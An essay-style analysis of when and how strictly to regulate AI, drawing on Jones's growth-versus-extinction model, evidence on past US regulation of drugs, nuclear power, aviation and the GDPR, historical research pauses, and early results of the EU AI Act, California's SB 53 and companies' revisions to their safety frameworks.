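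How long society should use AI in Jones's model depends on risk aversion, written as γ. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. At γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society shouldn't use AI at all when γ is 1 or higher.

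Jones also models a single decision to adopt AI or not, where all the risk comes at once. These are the highest chances of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, greater wealth can't justify much risk. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1 per cent at γ = 2, because there is a limit to how much better off wealth can make someone. Longer lives can justify more risk, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

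In Jones's model, caring more about future generations makes people more cautious if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk of extinction above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to 10 per cent of people dying. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk.

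The choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it is also unrealistic, because people could delay adoption until safety research had lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online post, extends Jones's model and includes the option of a pause. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pause was best for some of the values tested.

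The best length and timing of a pause depend on how quickly safety research makes progress, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two ways to handle this uncertainty. A government can fix the highest acceptable risk, so that slow research delays the next AI system, or fix a deadline, so that slow research leaves the system more dangerous. A later pause can do more good than an early one if safety researchers get more done per month as AI advances.

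### The cost of delay

Jones's result about longer lives supports a common argument against strict AI rules. Furman argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators should count the harm from slower AI as well as the harm from AI itself. More people might die of cancer because drug discovery took longer, or in car crashes because self-driving cars arrived later. He also wants regulators to compare AI with human performance, not perfection, because a self-driving car that sometimes crashes may still be safer than a human driver.

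In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which governments adopt solutions before they understand the problem. He says many AI proposals lack evidence that the problem exists or that the solution would work. But he accepts that rules are necessary where current law is inadequate and there are serious market failures. He also accepts that extinction risks may need more aggressive action if the danger proves large enough.

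The rule's cost should include any benefits of AI that it delays or prevents. In the two-period example, a perfect planner would do better to wait if these lost benefits raised the cost from 2 to more than 3 per period. Furman cites estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. If a rule delayed a one-point increase by a year, it would lower later output by about 1 per cent. If AI could raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent, as Jones assumes, a year's delay would lower output by about 8 per cent. But Jones points out that AI that powerful is also the most likely to threaten human survival.

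Most rules wouldn't delay all of these benefits either. A company can report the results of its safety tests without stopping work on a new drug. Delayed benefits are a much stronger argument against a long pause or a licence that takes years to obtain.

Cost-benefit analysis can also support a much bigger government response. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent of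 GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even for people who don't care about future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up 4 per cent of GDP during Covid to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

These calculations include only spending that reduces the risk. A government could spend 1 per cent of GDP badly and reduce the risk very little.

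### When the government makes mistakes

The benevolent planner always removes a rule that proves unnecessary. Suppose a real government fails to do so with probability *s*. AI is safe with probability 0.7, and an unneeded rule costs 2 in the second period, so the expected cost of acting at once rises to 2 + 1.4*s*. The expected cost of waiting is still 3, so acting at once is better if *s* is below about 0.71.

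The rule may also fail to prevent the harm. If it works only with probability *e*, acting leaves an extra expected loss of 3(1 − *e*) in the first period. At *s* = 0.5, the total is 2.7 + 3(1 − *e*), so the rule must work more than 90 per cent of the time to beat waiting. That reliability would be hard to achieve, because officials are only beginning to understand the technology. Lost benefits also matter more for this government than for the planner. Even if the rule always works, waiting is now better when the cost is above about 2.2 per period.

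The comparison so far is biased against acting early because it assumes that a government that waits will respond perfectly later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, cites earlier research showing that waiting is a real option only if there is a credible chance to act later and a limit to the losses in the meantime. A government that can't pass a law after discovering a danger gains little from waiting.

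Suppose a government that waits has only an even chance of adopting the rule once it learns that AI is dangerous, and that an unregulated second period would cause another loss of 10. A rule that always works would save 10 − 2 = 8 in that period. Failing to adopt it half the time adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.2 to the cost of waiting, for a total of 4.2. Acting now is better even if the government never removes an unneeded rule, because acting now would then cost only 3.4. With *s* at 0.5, the rule has to work only about two thirds of the time for acting now to be better.

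So whether the government's failings favour waiting depends on what they are. Waiting looks better if it mainly struggles to repeal rules or to write good ones, while acting early looks better if it mainly struggles to pass them. The recent American record of short-lived rules and stalled bills points somewhat towards trouble passing rules, although rules that are easy to remove may also be gone when people need them.

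### Building capacity before strict rules

A government could also try to become better at regulating before it decides how strict to be. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose this in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*. They think that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it. They argue that governments should start building capable agencies now, because this takes years, but avoid strict rules in the meantime.

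Their proposals include:

- requiring developers to report test results and security measures to the government;
- setting up independent audits and protecting employees who report dangers;
- paying enough to hire AI experts;
- funding government testing of advanced models;
- helping companies protect their models from theft.

They think the burden on companies is small. A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

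They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

In the two-period example, an agency that made later action certain would save a slow government up to 1.2, so it could be worth a good deal of money. But it wouldn't prevent the expected loss of 3 in the first period unless it led companies or officials to act sooner. A competent agency is also more likely to write an early rule that works and to drop one that is no longer necessary, which brings the cost of acting at once back towards 2. Both sides therefore have good reason to support building capacity, but its benefits don't by themselves show that strict rules should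 wait. Winter and Bullock's case for waiting depends on governments being too unprepared to write good strict rules today, and on the danger being far enough away for them to prepare.

They also say governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money on this, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. This argument leaves out the chance that a measure might do harm. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping and a 5 per cent chance of doing equal damage would be a waste of money. Winter and Bullock recognise that regulators might use new powers too eagerly or against political enemies. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list and want elected politicians to oversee the agencies, though this oversight may not help much if the politicians themselves abuse the powers.

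The break-in three months later supported their point about information, though a reporting duty might not have revealed the danger before the attack.

Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous capability in a test. In the two-period example, a trigger that always detected danger in time would cut the first-period cost to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, because the rule would apply only if AI were dangerous. A slow legislature would also not have to pass a new law in a crisis. Reliable triggers are hard to find, as Anthropic discovered with its pledge to pause.

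## Has regulating other technologies done more good than harm?

The case for acting early on AI depends on how often rules work and how often governments remove the ones that don't. AI regulation is too recent to estimate either, but governments have regulated drugs, reactors and aircraft for decades. That history can provide a base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases that turned out well, though the rate depends heavily on which cases count as similar.

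### The official totals

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, must report to Congress each year on the benefits and costs of federal rules. It adds up the agencies' own estimates for major rules, which typically affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The table below uses OMB's report on 1995 to 2001, OMB (2007), its figures for the ten years to 2015, and its *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025).

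| Rules issued | Benefits per year | Costs per year | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 to September 2001 | $49–68bn | $51–54bn | 0.9–1.3 |
| 1996 to 2006 | $99–484bn | $40–46bn | 2.2–12.1 |
| October 2005 to September 2015 | $208–672bn | $57–85bn | 2.4–11.8 |
| Fiscal year 2023 only | $49–78bn | $15–19bn | 2.6–5.2 |

The reports use dollars of different years, so only the last column can be compared across rows. Its lower figure is the lowest benefits divided by the highest costs, and its upper figure is the highest benefits divided by the lowest costs.

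The first two periods overlap by more than five years, but benefits barely cover costs in the first and easily exceed them in the second. A few large rules can make this much difference. OMB (2005) attributes most of the unusually high benefits in 2004 to one Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on off-road diesel engines, which falls only in the second period.

Administrations of both parties have published totals in which the benefits of regulation exceed the costs. According to POGO's *Regulatory Rhetoric Meets Regulatory Research*, OMB (2017), the first such report under President Trump, put the benefits of a decade of major rules at $287 billion to $911 billion a year and the costs at $78 billion to $115 billion.

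At the midpoints of the 2023 estimates, these rules produced about $3.70 in benefits for each dollar of cost. Agencies would have had to overstate the benefits almost fourfold for the rules to do no net good. Five EPA rules supplied a little under half of that year's benefits but most of the costs, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025), so environmental rules don't explain the whole result.

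The totals leave out most regulation, however. Agencies publish 3,000 to 4,000 rules a year, as the Cato Institute's *OMB's Reported Benefits of Regulation* points out, but the 2023 total includes only the 19 for which agencies put both benefits and costs into dollars. OMB warns that the sum of such estimates may be neither precise nor complete. It also says that effects on privacy and foreign affairs may be large but are hard to quantify, and AI rules could affect both.

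Some official figures have the opposite bias. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) estimates that repealing Biden-era rules would add 0.29 percentage points a year to economic growth for 20 years. The estimate assumes that the rules have no market benefits, an assumption that is "surely violated in practice", according to a footnote. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* (2025), which lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulations, likewise records only costs and cost savings. Using these figures as a base rate would make nearly every rule appear harmful.

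### Agencies grade their own rules

OMB's totals are mostly forecasts made by the agencies proposing the rules. The agencies often assume that everyone will comply, and they have an obvious reason to make their own proposals look good. Hahn and Malik (2004), in *Is Regulation Good for You?*, found that about 80 per cent of rules, including every rule at several agencies, would pass a cost-benefit test based on the midpoints of these estimates. They thought this was probably too good to be true.

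In 2005, OMB checked the forecasts for 47 rules that academics or government agencies had studied again after several years. It called a forecast accurate if the later estimate was within 25 per cent of it.

| Forecast | Benefits | Costs | Ratio of benefits to costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Too high | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Too low | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Not checked | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Agencies overestimated benefits far more often than they underestimated them. The true bias could be larger, because 12 of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts were for pesticide bans. These forecasts were easy to get right, since a ban nearly always reduces a pesticide's use by the amount the agency predicted.

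Some of the errors were very large. Later studies found no benefits from three workplace safety rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation. The third brake light on cars prevented only an eighth as much harm as officials had predicted and cost twice as much, yet OMB still considered it very cost-effective. For at least nine of the 47 rules, predicted benefits were more than four times the actual benefits, and an error of that size would wipe out the average gain in the 2023 figures. But the sample covers less than a tenth of the major rules of its period, and nobody knows whether researchers tended to pick the bad ones.

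Agencies can also choose the wrong baseline. In 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule against strains and similar injuries at work, estimated to cost $4.8 billion a year. OSHA predicted that the rule would cut these injuries from about 647,000 to 517,000 over ten years. Congress repealed the rule in 2001 before it took effect, but by 2003 the number had fallen to about 435,000 anyway. According to OMB, employers already had strong reasons to prevent injuries, since they pay for compensation and lost work. A 2002 change in how employers recorded injuries makes the comparison less certain. Still, evaluations of AI laws could make a similar mistake by crediting a law with safety work that companies might have done without it.

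### Costs are often lower than predicted

Agencies also tend to overestimate what their rules will cost, which partly offsets the bias in their favour. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted and actual direct costs for 25 environmental and workplace rules. Total costs were lower than predicted for 12 rules, about right for five and higher for two. The evidence was too thin to judge the other six. (The abstract says that costs exceeded the prediction for six rules, but that is the count for cost per unit of pollution.)

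Innovation was one reason that limiting sulphur dioxide from power stations in the United States cost less than expected. Officials expected the equipment that cleans exhaust gases to remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, but it removed about 95 per cent. Power companies could also mix in much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought possible. Early industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150.

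The other main reason some rules cost less than expected is that fewer companies complied, or there was less pollution to remove than officials thought, so the benefits were smaller too. Per unit of pollution, the EPA and OSHA overestimated costs about as often as they underestimated them. The overestimates were clearest for rules that used prices or tradable permits. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of these eight rules, perhaps because companies could look for the cheapest way to comply.

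*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. A 2011 review, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reports that most studies found that costs were overestimated more often than underestimated.

These studies cover the direct costs of particular rules. Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, says OMB's cost totals are generally acknowledged to be too low because they omit so much. Harrington and colleagues note that models of the whole economy put the long-run cost of regulation 30 to 50 per cent above direct spending. If the benefits in the 2023 figures were half the midpoint and the costs 50 per cent higher, the rules would still produce a small gain, with about $1.24 in benefits for every dollar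 spent.

### Winston's case that government failure costs more

*Government Failure versus Market Failure* (Winston, 2006) reached a much harsher verdict. It reviewed decades of mostly academic research on US policies meant to correct market failures, and included the few success stories Winston found. It concluded that government failure may cost considerably more than market failure, and that flawed policies cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

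Winston and OMB mostly counted different things. His summary table estimates losses from farm price supports, tariffs and quotas, and the bad management of highways, airports and public transport that total $66 billion to $82 billion a year in 2000 dollars. None of these losses comes from a safety rule, so they are better evidence about subsidies for AI companies or limits on trade in chips than about safety tests.

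Winston also sets a stricter standard than whether a policy did more good than harm. He counts a policy as a government failure if the government could have solved the problem much more efficiently. He describes some policies as "expensive" successes for this reason. Someone could accept most of his evidence and still prefer the actual rules to having none.

Winston thinks markets usually work even when customers lack information, because people read reviews, talk to friends and rely on certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories. But he agrees that markets do serious damage when the harm falls on people outside the transaction, as with air pollution. An AI catastrophe would also harm outsiders. For pollution he prefers taxes and tradable permits to detailed orders, which fits what Harrington and colleagues found about costs.

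His method tends to undervalue rules that prevent rare events, because there is very little to measure when a disaster doesn't happen. He accepts that drug regulators may have kept harmful products off the market, but notes that nobody had confirmed this empirically. It is reasonable to leave unconfirmed benefits out of a review, but doing so can exclude real benefits of this kind.

### Drug approval

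Drug approval is the best-known case of a safety rule that may have done net harm. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, with little evidence that the lost drugs were mainly ineffective ones. He estimated that the law harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending. Winston gives the same range for the cost of approval delays.

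Peltzman estimated the value of drugs from how their sales changed as doctors gained experience with them. Critics replied that sales are a poor guide when doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works, the problem the law was meant to address. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. Peltzman compared the years before and after the law, so he probably blamed it for some losses that would have happened anyway.

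Thalidomide is weak evidence for the 1962 law. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market under the previous law, which already required evidence of safety. The case supports having a competent official with the power to refuse approval, but it doesn't show that the new law's requirement to prove effectiveness was worth the delay.

A later reform suggests that how well an agency works matters as much as how strict its rules are. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approval had saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The legal standard for approval had stayed much the same, so some of the earlier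 harm came from a shortage of staff. An AI licence that took two years because the agency had too few reviewers would do the same kind of harm.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulation may have caused deaths by keeping reactors from replacing coal. Our World in Data, a research group that compiles global statistics, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. A typical large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If coal supplies that electricity instead, delaying the reactor by five years causes about 1,000 more deaths.

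Suppose the delay lets engineers make the reactor safer, and that a severe accident would kill 10,000 people. If the alternative is coal, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of such an accident over the reactor's lifetime by more than 10 percentage points, which is implausible for a modern design. If the alternative is gas, five years of delay causes about 120 deaths, so the reduction needs to exceed only 1.2 points. Including the cost of evacuations and abandoned land would strengthen the case for delay under both alternatives, while including climate damage from coal and gas would weaken it.

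The low death rate from nuclear power is partly a result of the rules, so the figures can't show how safe reactors would be without them. They do show that closing safe reactors is harmful. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced the reactors.

American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Regulators could keep tightening requirements without any obvious limit, which discouraged new plants, but so did slow growth in electricity demand, high interest rates, poor construction management and, later, cheap gas. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

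The two nuclear rules in OMB's sample turned out well individually. A 1988 rule on plants that lose their electricity supply had slightly larger benefits than predicted, and a 1984 rule on reactors that fail to shut down cost about half as much as predicted. But many reasonable rules could still add up to a system in which few companies want to build reactors. An agency that evaluates its rules one at a time would miss this, and someone judging AI regulation could make the same mistake.

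### Aviation safety

Air travel is the most encouraging case. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one in about 350,000 passengers who boarded an airliner from 1968 to 1977 died. From 2018 to 2022, one in 13.7 million did, which made flying about 39 times safer.

Regulation isn't responsible for all of that. Engines, simulators and weather forecasts improved, and airlines lose customers when their planes crash. Every large country regulates aviation, so there is no unregulated industry to compare it with. But regulation plausibly contributed a lot, given how the rules work. A regulator must approve each aircraft design before airlines can use it. After a crash, investigators who are independent of that regulator publish the causes, and the regulator can order every airline to fix the same fault, so one airline's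 accident makes all of them safer. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system with some protection from punishment.

Aircraft certification still fails when the regulator depends too much on the company. American officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. It would be harder to withdraw an AI model that people had already downloaded.

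Some aviation rules have not been worthwhile. The federal government stopped controlling air fares and routes after 1978. Winston treats this deregulation as a clear benefit, and flying continued to get safer after it. He also reports that rules on aircraft noise cost airlines $5 billion more than they were worth to homeowners.

Officials have sometimes recognised that a stricter rule would backfire. Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated in 2003 that requiring safety seats for infants on American flights would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. If 5 to 10 per cent of the families drove instead because of the extra fare, the additional child deaths on the roads would outnumber those prevented in the air. The government decided not to require the seats.

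### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer parallel to AI regulation than the other cases because it applies to software and to almost every kind of business. It took effect in May 2018 and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Researchers have studied the costs of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with quasi-experiments, which compare groups that a policy did and did not reach. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States, and found that the number of venture deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the American trend. The effect is short-term, and the comparison is imperfect because American companies with European users had to obey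 the law too. Some investors may also have moved money from Europe to America, which would count twice in the gap, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the one-third figure exaggerates the loss. The fall in new apps may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which few will become popular. The law applied to nearly all apps in the store at once, so the study mostly compares the store before and after the law took effect and can't rule out every other cause.

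The law also helped large companies, at least temporarily. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, by 15 per cent in the week after it took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mainly in favour of Google and Facebook. Both changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018, although an effect remained in advertising.

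People did get some privacy in return. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that after the law took effect, a company tracking visitors to travel websites could see 12.5 per cent fewer of them. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years later, European companies were storing 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones, so there was less for thieves to steal.

But there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on any of this. Many people say they value privacy highly and then give their data away for a small discount, and they rarely know what will happen to it. An economist who counts lost apps and deals but gives privacy no value will conclude that the law did harm. Even so, the law could have provided the same protection with less harm. It put duties on hobbyist app developers that a regulator could have limited to companies holding data on millions of people.

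### When temporary bans end

Some people who worry about AI want a pause, not a set of rules. Governments and scientists have paused other technologies, with very different results:

| Pause | How it began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers stopped some experiments voluntarily | Replaced by US safety guidelines in 1976 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The nuclear powers stopped testing informally | Broke down in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground |
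| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | Bans and moratoria in many countries | Most still in force |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Three-month shutdown of older plants after Fukushima | Led to a full phase-out, which ended in 2023 |
| Consumer genetic tests, 2013 | The FDA stopped one company's health reports | Approved in stages from 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government paused funding for some virus experiments | Lifted in 2017; a new pause followed in 2025 |

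Pauses tended to end when officials or scientists could agree on what would make the work acceptable. In 1974, biologists stopped combining DNA from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California and matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, such as sealed laboratories or microbes that can't survive outside them. Researchers could then resume work under these guidelines. The FDA could likewise ask a genetic testing company to show that its tests were accurate.

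Bans lasted longer where the objection wasn't only about safety. Making human cloning safer would not satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong in itself. Few companies were losing money from the cloning bans, so nobody lobbied hard to lift them. In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had wanted a phase-out for decades, and an accident in Japan gave them the majority they needed.

A pause can also end without solving the problem. The US government lifted its 2014 pause once it had a new process for reviewing risky virus research, but the dispute continued and President Trump ordered another pause in 2025. Both pauses worked mainly through federal funding, so they had less effect on privately funded laboratories. This matters for AI because private companies pay for most frontier development.

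These examples are too few and too different to estimate the probability that an AI pause would become permanent. They do suggest that the conditions for ending it would matter a great deal. If companies had to prove that a model is safe in every situation, the pause might last for decades, because nobody knows how to prove this. A requirement to pass specified tests by a fixed date would be easier to meet, although officials could extend it. Chips and methods would also keep improving during a long pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. That would give governments a reason to keep the pause in place.

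AI also has much richer potential supporters than cloning or gain-of-function research does, so a pause would face far more pressure to end early. A worldwide ban would have to restrain every country that could profit from breaking it, and as training gets cheaper, enforcement might require intrusive surveillance.

### How AI changes the starting estimate

Based on these cases, a reasonable starting assumption is that safety rules with measurable effects usually do more good than harm, though the net benefit is smaller than agencies predict. The evidence comes mainly from known hazards with identifiable causes. AI differs from these in several ways, some of which make regulation more likely to do net good and others less likely.

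The speed of AI progress mostly lowers the estimate of how much good regulating it would do. Drug and aircraft rules can stay useful for decades, whereas a test for one generation of AI models may miss what the next can do. Broughel lists regulation's failure to keep pace as a separate risk of AI. But fast progress could make compliance cheaper, as it did with sulphur dioxide, if a rule sets a goal and lets developers choose how to meet it.

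AI is harder to approve in advance than a drug because it has so many uses. The FDA can evaluate a drug against one disease, but the same AI model can write a cover letter, find a flaw in a power grid's software and advise a patient, and no regulator can check every use. The GDPR shows that imposing the same duties on everyone who makes or uses a general technology can be expensive. Agencies already regulate many uses of AI in medicine, finance and transport, so a new AI law could leave those uses to them.

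Rules aimed at frontier AI developers are more likely to do more good than harm because there are few such developers. A regulator can inspect a handful of companies closely, as it does with makers of large aircraft, and their compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training a model. But the regulator may come to depend on those companies for expertise, which contributed to the regulatory failure over the 737 MAX. The advantage of having few companies to regulate would also shrink if many more could train dangerous models.

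Because AI could do irreversible harm, prevention is more valuable than in almost any case OMB has counted. Learning from accidents worked best in aviation, but investigators can't learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem because they have seen so few severe accidents that they must estimate the benefits of many rules from models and near misses. An AI regulator would also need reports of near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which is a good reason to copy aviation's reporting and investigation before copying drug approval.

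Governments' limited expertise in AI lowers the estimate of how much good regulating it would do today. Frances Kelsey could recognise weak evidence about thalidomide because she was trained in both medicine and pharmacology, and her agency had the power to demand more. Few governments have many people who could do the same for a frontier model, and AI companies can pay those people far more. The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that money can fix part of this within a few years. Until then, the favourable record of established agencies better indicates how AI regulators could eventually perform than how they would perform now.

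## What have AI rules and public testing bodies achieved, and at what cost?

Agencies that approve drugs and aircraft have decades of results, but the main European and American laws aimed at frontier AI developers have applied only since August 2025. Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws prevented an accident. The evidence is better on what companies wrote because of the rules, and there is some evidence on what they did differently.

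*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed method for scoring the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It covers what the policies provide on paper and doesn't estimate whether enforcement works.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires outside evaluation if the company can find a qualified evaluator. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees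 these requirements, couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" and must not punish staff who raise concerns, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect a year later, so it has no results to measure yet.

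| | EU AI Act, most powerful models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

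A 3 per cent fine on a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A large developer could treat California's fine as a minor expense, though it would still dislike the publicity.

### What companies wrote

SB 53 has led developers to write new documents. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework that went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But most leading developers had published a safety framework before the law took effect. The more important change is that large developers must now follow the frameworks they publish.

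In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied it, saying it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. This dispute would have had no legal importance a few months earlier.

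A company that must obey its own promises has a reason to make weaker ones. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, provides some evidence on whether this happened. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time, and checked whether each company's account of the revision made clear what had changed. Of 392 important changes, companies left out 30 per cent and mentioned another 34 per cent only in general terms. They did not clearly identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold about AI speeding up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

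About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure overstates the weakening because it excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, about 230 changes weakened the frameworks and about 250 strengthened them. Even then, a vague new commitment may be worth less than the firm one it replaced.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67 per cent in those made afterwards, so the duty hasn't obviously made their accounts more complete. The share of weakened commitments fell from 78 to 72 per cent, so there is no sign that companies began weakening them more often either. Both comparisons are weak because they rest on only three revisions before the law and five after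 it. Language models also did much of the coding of the changes, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements.

A marked-up copy of the old framework would show every edit and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it dropped its pledge to pause.

The EU's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data had even less effect at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five against up to 242 criteria. The Swiss project Apertus did best, with 93 per cent for transparency. Microsoft got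 33 per cent, partly because it answered a question about its data by saying that it follows all relevant laws. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but many of the big developers had released newer ones.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that publishing a detailed summary of training data could expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims that cost more than the fine for not publishing. The incentive to publish is even weaker under AB 2013, a California law on training data, because the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation and there is no clear way to enforce the law.

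In late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor discussed compliance with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Other requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the office, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. If the companies now publish the missing summaries, it will probably be more because of the threat of fines than because of the original duty.

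### Incident reports after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI reported the July break-in to the EU's AI Office under a law that had no federal equivalent in the United States. This is probably the clearest case so far of an AI-specific law getting safety information to a government.

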